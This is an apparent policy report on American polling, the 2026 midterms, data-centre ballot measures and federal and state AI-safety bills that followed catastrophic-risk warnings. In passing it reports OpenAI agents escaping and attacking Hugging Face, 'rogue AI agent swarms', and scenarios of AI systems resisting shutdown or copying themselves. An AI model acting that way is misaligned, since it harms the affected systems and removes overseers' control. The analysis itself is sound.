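In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risk make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance so that they could not select a convenient result afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased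 concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which was much higher to begin with.

This is stronger evidence than the Harvard survey because the researchers, not the participants, chose who saw which message. It counts heavily against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about everything else. But reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than months of coverage. The experiments also don't test whether extinction crowds out present harms in newspapers and legislatures, where front-page space and hearing time are limited. That could happen even if readers can take on a new worry without giving up an old one.

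American polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 fit the experimental result. In an October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would increase. Even after several weeks of unusually prominent warnings about human extinction, fewer people (33%) saw a high risk of it than of these more familiar dangers.

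Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar ranking when it asked Americans which of two dangers worried them more. People using AI to harm humanity was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous AI agents harming humanity was the greater worry for 33%. Warnings about loss of control are about the second danger, which fewer people put first even after a summer in which AI agents had broken into a company by themselves.

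### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly that autumn. Politico commissioned a survey from the London firm Public First, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) appeared two days later. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table gives the main results of these polls and of those from Quinnipiac and ABC, all of which sampled American adults.

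| Poll | When, and sample size where published | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September; 2,064 | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Same survey | Is AI "good enough", so that development should pause, or should it continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
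| CBS News | 16–18 September; 2,051 | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? How should development proceed? | Most worry that they will; the preference is to slow development, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September; 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
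| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Which of four options on the pace of development is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, in Los Angeles Times | Before the November midterms | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% "high risk" |

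Someone could cite these polls to say that 73%, 63% or 33% of Americans fear for human survival. The figures are compatible because the questions set different thresholds. Quinnipiac's 73% includes anyone who is at least somewhat concerned that future systems "could potentially" be a threat. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 3% could reasonably express that concern to Quinnipiac and also tell ABC that the risk is not high.

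The polls differ much less in the share of people who gave the strongest answers. In Quinnipiac's poll 38% were very concerned, in Politico's 37% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and in ABC's 33% saw a high risk. These answers measure different things, but together they suggest that about a third of Americans hold the fear strongly. A larger group is uneasy without being convinced. Few people dismiss the risk outright. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that only 7% told Politico there was no risk at all.

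YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, reports that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. That group should logically include anyone who fears that AI will do so, yet it is smaller than Quinnipiac's 73%. The six months of alarming news between the polls may explain part of the gap. But YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end humanity and Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten it, so the 32-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the warnings.

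The wording of questions about policy matters as much. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. When Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, 48% chose the pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop. The surveys were up to a year apart, but alarm was growing over that year, so support for a pause is unlikely to have fallen so sharply. More likely, many people who support a pause when it is the only cautious option would be satisfied with a slowdown.

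Support for doing something is much firmer than support for any particular measure. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% chose one of the two cautious options, and 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. The questions gave respondents little information about the costs. When Reuters/Ipsos mentioned competition, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important for the United States to stay ahead. None of these polls asked how much lost income or delayed medical progress people would accept in exchange for safer development.

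### Whether the warnings of 2026 moved opinion

Small changes in a poll question's wording can produce what looks like a shift in opinion. YouGov (2026) found in a poll on 9–11 May 2026 that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. Three weeks later, it asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents gave that answer, which implies a national figure in the mid-sixties. The drop could reflect a real change in opinion or the new wording, and the two polls aren't enough to tell which. Pollsters need to repeat the same question to measure a trend reliably.

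Polls that repeated the same questions show concern about AI rising before September 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. Each poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so a 7-point change is unlikely to be chance. The share saying AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose faster in Quinnipiac's polls, by 11 points from April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

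Pew's long-running question on whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life shows a different trend. Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025) reports that the "more concerned" share reached 50% in 2025, 13 points higher than in 2021. But Pew had already recorded 52% in 2023, so the whole rise happened in the first two years, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Fox and Pew results can both be right if the number of worried people stayed roughly level after 2023 while some of them became more worried.

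The most useful comparison covers the months of the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a 3-point difference between two polls of about 1,300 people could easily be sampling error.

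In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown and greater oversight, so either the warnings had little effect on general attitudes or they changed a narrower belief that these questions do not measure. Someone could become much more afraid of extinction in 2030 without changing their mind about whether AI is making daily life worse. A question about extinction asked in identical words in August and October would have been far more informative.

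Many of the policy preferences in the autumn polls were also much older than the warnings of September 2026. In September 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, as Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February 2026, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% in the autumn. The questions were worded differently, which could hide a small change, but there is no sign of a large one.

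The warnings may have had more effect on which side people took. In YouGov's poll around the start of June, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to think AI was advancing too quickly. By the time of the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. Between the two polls, President Trump had come out against slowing down and called the warnings a hoax. Republicans may have followed him, though the change of pollster and wording could also account for some of the gap. Other autumn polls found smaller divisions. Politico's found that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that Harris voters backed a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%.

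Nearly all of these figures come from the United States, which is unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 25 countries in 2025, 34% of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. The question is about AI in daily life, so it is a poor measure of how people elsewhere see catastrophic risk. But the results suggest that South Koreans could respond quite differently to a warning that Americans are receptive to.

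### Trust in the people giving the warning

AI company leaders are among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe, and few Americans trust them. Quinnipiac found that 45% had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% did not have much, and 3% had a lot. Yet about half of respondents to Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing.

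These findings conflict less than they seem to. People can doubt that a chief executive will put their safety ahead of profit and still believe him when he says his product is dangerous, much as they might believe a car maker that issues a recall. Distrust may even make the warning more alarming, because people then think that someone untrustworthy controls a frightening technology.

These polls do not show whether a warning is more persuasive when it comes from an executive, a resigning employee or an independent scientist. Neither do the two studies, because the Harvard survey had only one speaker and Hoes and Gilardi compared different messages. Coxon's identity may therefore have contributed a lot to his reach without helping him persuade more people than an anonymous headline would have.

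Low trust in AI companies has clearer implications for policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. People disagree about who those officials should answer to. According to AP-NORC, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought it would handle AI better than the other party.

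When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. The industry led narrowly even though people have little trust in its leaders, perhaps because voters believe politicians do not understand the technology. In a Future of Life Institute survey that included scientific organisations as options, respondents ranked two kinds of these organisations and national regulators above the companies. Legislators who want to act on public concern therefore have strong support for oversight but much less guidance on who should do it.

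### What the November 2026 vote was about

AI appeared to become a deciding issue for voters in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Data centres are the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Because the figure covers both AI and data centres, it does not by itself show that warnings about catastrophe influenced votes.

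The NBC News exit poll result cannot support that conclusion. The question may have combined two issues that people can feel differently about, but reports disagree on whether it did. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, describes the poll as asking about data centres alone, with 23% calling them crucial and 33% a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". If the question mentioned only data centres, the result is even weaker evidence of views about extinction.

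Voters can also easily call an issue a major factor when a pollster has just brought it up, and they can say the same about several other issues. CBS News notes that data centres were not voters' most crucial issue. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as the top concerns. Asking people to name the most important issue without prompting, or to choose between issues, is a tougher test of salience.

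The reasons people give for opposing data centres are mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that 65% of the 1,000 American adults in their August poll opposed data centres in their own community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% noise or other effects on their quality of life, and 10% higher utility bills. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. Fear of catastrophe could be present only in that last group, which must also include people who are worried about jobs or simply dislike the companies.

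The form of the question matters here too. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. In the August survey, only 10% cited electricity, and opinion can hardly have changed that much between the two polls. Quinnipiac's percentages add up to well over 100, so people could evidently give more than one reason, probably from a list, while the August survey left them to think of their own. Many people agree that bills are a problem once somebody mentions them. In both polls, the leading reasons concern a data centre's local effects.

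Views of AI itself still play some part in opposition to data centres. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as the rising price of energy. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so it may attract objections to the rest of the industry. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as separate forms of opposition to the industry. The exit poll supports a link between hostility to data centres and a general dislike of AI, but it did not test for a link with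 fear of extinction.

Local ballot measures on data centres provide harder evidence, because people were voting directly on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most reliable count, covering 41 fully counted local measures in ten states on 3 November. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for certain industrial projects.

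Most other totals count something slightly different. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives at least 33 of 41 because it appeared before counting had finished. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, uses a tally for the whole year by the elections website Ballotpedia, with at least 50 measures, 47 of them decided and 46 in favour of limits. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's figure of 44 restrictions approved in November, 21 of them in Ohio, which is hard to reconcile with a complete list of 41. The result was overwhelming on any of these counts.

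The New Republic's headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres is wrong. No state voted as a whole, Harwood sided with development, and most local measures were not bans. Javaid (2026), in *From data centers to abortion*, describes size limits and public hearing requirements as well as complete bans. Many measures applied only to large projects, typically those drawing more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited period, such as 180 days. The National Law Review lists voters' main concerns as electricity demand, the size of the buildings, the use of farmland and open land, and whether the community has a say. Keith Durkin of Ohio Northern University, whose own poll found 55% of Ohio adults opposed to local data centres, likewise points to household electricity bills and grid reliability.

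The places that voted were also not representative of the country, since measures most likely reached the ballot where a project was planned and residents had already organised against it. National polls show that opposition to data centres extends well beyond those towns, but a vote on a 25-megawatt limit does not show what voters think about superintelligence. Candidates could reasonably conclude from the November results that opposing a data centre wins votes. They had much less evidence that supporting a pause in frontier AI development would do the same.

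## How legislatures respond

By September 2026, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, although Americans had long been worried about AI. Legislatures always have more problems than time to deal with them, so a worry that most voters share can go years without a hearing. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of how legislatures come to take up a problem, and each implies something different about what a warning can achieve.

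### Three accounts of how problems reach the agenda

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three streams in policymaking that run largely independently of one another. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials think need action. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have already drafted and debated. The politics stream covers elections, the national mood and who holds which office. A law becomes likely when someone joins all three during a "policy window", which is usually brief. On this account, warnings should mostly help existing proposals, because advocates keep their solutions ready and attach them to whatever problem is getting attention. Those proposals should still fail if political conditions are unfavorable, however alarming the problem is.

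In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of disasters such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills, Thomas Birkland defines focusing events as sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. They have most effect when an organised group is ready to use them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits the definition reasonably well, although the facts came out in instalments over six weeks. Jacob Coxon's resignation does not, because it harmed nobody. If Birkland's account applies here, legislators are likely to cite the attack more than predictions of extinction when they justify action.

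Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on environmental policy, he argued that the public discovers a problem with alarm, expects a quick solution, learns how much it would cost, and gradually loses interest. He thought this cycle was typical of problems that do not directly harm most people and that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority. Catastrophic AI risk has both features so far, so Downs would expect interest to peak soon after Coxon's thread and fall as the costs became clear. He also noticed that agencies founded during a period of enthusiasm tend to outlive it, which gives campaigners a reason to get legislation passed early.

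### What Congress already had in hand

Most of the bills that members of Congress promoted in September 2026 predated Coxon's resignation. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced their bill for a federal programme to assess advanced AI. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Its first finding is that "leading experts and industry leaders have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI. Although the 2023 pause letter did not stop any company from training models, the bill cites it, along with Hinton, Bengio and the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

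On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill on catastrophic risk, came out of that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on 23 July, though Crowell & Moring date it to June.

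Obernolte introduced the bill in the same week that news broke of the OpenAI agents' escape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The attack may have drawn attention to the bill, but it cannot be the reason the bill was written. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the June draft already had a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, along with duties to publish safety plans and submit to audits. The same six members of Congress backed both texts.

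Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, five days before Coxon spoke. Their announcement did refer to the attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Congress from September to December 2026

The resignation drew a broader reaction from legislators than earlier statements by AI company staff had, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Some of those who responded seldom take part in debates about AI. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the committee that allocates federal spending, called for new rules. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked the Speaker to convene a special session on AI. Hawley and Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI, but asked about its agents rather than Coxon's forecasts.

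The most serious negotiations were in the Senate, between the Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. These talks began before Coxon resigned, though press reports described them alongside the alarm over him. Thune was already working on a bill in July, and said he had been "for quite a while". On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

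Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes the draft, based on accounts from a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators were also considering a role for the federal courts if the government wanted to block a release.

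The talks soon ran into trouble. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported on 11 September that senators disagreed over how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, had raised her concerns in public. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were enough, which suggested he would not sign a new law. AI-related shares fell around the world that day after company heads called for a slower pace, so one cost of slowing down was visible within a week of the warning.

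Hawley and Blumenthal kept pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such agents could do to computer infrastructure. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a narrower bill requiring a shutdown mechanism that companies would control. He said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

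By 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's thread, the bipartisan talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that a committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Hinton also gave legislators a closed briefing that autumn. The briefing was an effect at the agenda stage, but because it was private, outsiders have little evidence of whether it changed any positions.

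The House had made more progress, though mainly on other subjects. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that bills carrying most of the June package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. On 4 December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final law. According to Crowell & Moring, the Senate had voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections against higher electricity costs from data centres. A large bipartisan majority was therefore willing to act on an AI problem that affected household bills.

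Kingdon's account fits these months best, since old bills gained new supporters while the politics blocked all of them. The theory is hard to refute because almost any failure can be attributed to a missing stream. But it correctly predicted that warnings would mainly revive existing proposals, and that prediction could easily have been wrong.

These events partly support Birkland's account. Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders all cited the attack, but it had been public for more than seven weeks when Coxon resigned, and the wider group of legislators spoke up only after the resignation. The attack may have made the danger credible and the resignation may have made it urgent, but this is a guess, because there is only one case of each and further incidents came to light in the same days.

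The talks stalled once legislators had to agree on who would bear which duties, which fits Downs's account, but interest did not collapse. The FRONTIER Act had five co-sponsors when Obernolte introduced it and 11 by mid-November. Downs described cycles that last for years, so three months is too short to refute his account.

### Three federal bills compared

The FRONTIER Act, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all respond to catastrophic AI risk, but they make different assumptions about it. The FRONTIER Act would let companies build increasingly capable models under supervision. Its duties increase with a developer's size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it and report critical safety incidents. A developer that has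 also spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. If its spending exceeds $10 billion and its revenue exceeds $5 billion, it must also retain a licensed outside body, which can inspect its unredacted records at any time.

That outside body would judge whether the developer has reached an "acceptable" level of protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Under a literal reading, a model with a real chance of killing thousands of people could pass if its expected benefits were large enough. The commerce department could raise the thresholds for computing power and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If researchers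 learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

The government could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh evidence. An order would require a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face as a loss of control, but the attack is unlikely to have justified an emergency order.

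The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act starts from the premise that nobody can make superintelligence safe. Its reach depends on how it defines the term. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the covered systems as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. This is a much lower bar than outperforming all humans at essentially everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models meet it. Crowell & Moring list more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban would cover systems that companies already operate if meeting one of these criteria were enough, but it might cover none if a system had to meet them all.

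The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is much narrower. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. That would help against a system that has gone wrong but still runs on its developer's computers. It would help less in the scenario that worries Hinton and Coxon most, in which a system resists being switched off or has already copied itself elsewhere.

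| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations; more duties with higher spending and revenue | Developing or deploying superintelligence; "advanced AI development" for the pause | Being a covered company; a catastrophic incident for a shutdown order |
| Duty | Safety framework, audits, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders | Never build superintelligence; pause advanced AI until a regulator has rules in place | Keep the ability to shut systems down, and do so when ordered |
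| Enforcer | Commerce department, US attorney general, state attorneys general who opt in | New cabinet-level agency | Homeland security secretary |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order, and criminal liability if wilful | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Crowell & Moring describe none |
| Status in late 2026 | In House committees | Introduced in both chambers in September | Lieu still seeking support |

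Any of these bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### The votes needed in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* puts them at 260 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Republicans were favoured to win two Louisiana runoffs due on 12 December. The totals are based on media projections, not certified results, though a recount in Minnesota had settled the 260th seat.

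| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Winning over four Republican senators is attainable. Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune have all supported some form of AI safety legislation, though no single bill has the support of all four. An override is much harder, particularly in the Senate, where a quarter of Republicans would have to defy their own president, compared with about a sixth in the House. The thresholds of 67 senators and 290 representatives assume that everyone votes. An override needs two-thirds of the members voting, so if four Republican senators did not vote, 64 votes would be enough. Ending debate takes 60 votes when no seat is vacant, even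 if some senators are absent.

These figures are also based on Democrats agreeing with one another, which they probably will not. A member who wants to ban superintelligence may see the FRONTIER Act as permission to build it, and one who wants to protect California's laws has a separate reason to oppose the Act.

Much therefore depends on Trump. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that shortly before the vote he promised to become "Mr. Veto", then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and favours slowing AI down, sets out ways round a veto. Congress could start with popular measures such as protection for whistleblowers, or put AI provisions into the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to block. Senators could also question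 or hold up nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath, but these steps would not create binding rules. Wiblin doubts that any of this would be enough, and he expects a veto-proof majority only after another shock at least as great as the attack and Coxon's resignation. He is an advocate guessing at the future, but judging by the numbers, he is right that such a majority would be hard to reach.

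### State law, committees and money

The longest-running dispute is over state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and its audit requirements would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Supporters argue that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group, said states had acted as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

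The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but it would leave in place general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people use AI. Trahan's office says the targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On paper, the federal bill is tougher than California's SB 53 because it adds compulsory audits and emergency orders. But if those proved too weak, states could no longer go further, and they have so far passed such laws faster than Congress. The Senate negotiators were discussing a similar block on state enforcement, so a bill without one may have trouble attracting Republicans.

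A committee chair can stop a bill by never scheduling it. The June draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its authors divided it. Lieu has asked Democratic leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI, and senators have discussed a new Senate committee without agreeing on one. A single committee would give opponents fewer places to block a bill, but it would take power from existing chairs, whose support would be needed to create it.

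The AI industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single light national standard in place of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards and belongs to a network that Carson co-founded. Voters therefore heard about AI policy partly through advertising paid for by rival developers or people close to them.

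Some candidates with strong positions on AI safety won. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, was elected to the House. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, called for a pause. But all three are Democrats, and their party took more House seats that year than at any time since 1993. Telling whether their positions helped would require comparing their results with those of similar Democrats in similar districts who said little about AI.

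Their arrival will change what Congress discusses, regardless of why they were elected. Besides El-Sayed, the Democrat Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, and Cantwell wants companies to report unsafe instances of it. A few years ago, hardly anyone outside AI research used the term "recursive self-improvement". Legislators have evidently picked up the content of the warnings as well as the alarm, though it is impossible to tell which warning they got it from.

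### Campaigns for a halt

Some citizens' groups want far more than any of the leading bills would provide. Irreplaceable, whose slogan is "Freeze AI Now", organised a national walkout for 20 October 2026 and in early December launched a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its model was the 1980s movement to freeze nuclear arsenals. Irreplaceable drew directly on the insider warnings, quoting Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction in *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

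Phil Aroneanu, the group's executive director, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. But the same Congress would first have to pass the pause. A short, simple bill might be easier to draft than a long regulatory one, but Trump could veto either.

The coalition's makeup may also be a problem. Its 18 partners for the walkout include the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. They can turn out large crowds and put pressure on Democrats, but overriding a veto would require the votes of 11 Republican senators, who have little reason to fear these groups. Conservative critics have already noticed that the campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the original freeze "an idea of unmatched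 strategic vacuity".

### California, New York and Illinois

While Congress debated, states passed binding rules. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was unusually closely tied to the warnings. The Center for AI Safety had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill. Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or similarly severe harm, be able to shut a model down completely, and submit to outside audits. Before the final vote, legislators removed a planned state agency for frontier models and weakened the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.

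Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He appears to have accepted the warning but not the bill's remedy, and he asked a group of academics to advise on a different one.

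Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of their advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and serious incidents must be reported to the state within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement, and a plan for compulsory outside audits was removed late in the negotiations. The warnings are most visible in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, a worry once confined to researchers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, follows that definition almost word for word.

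On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's thread, Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors should evaluate AI products. The thread could not have influenced the law's text, because California's legislature had to finish passing bills by 31 August. That week's pressure might have contributed to OpenAI's support for the law, which a company executive announced at around the same time.

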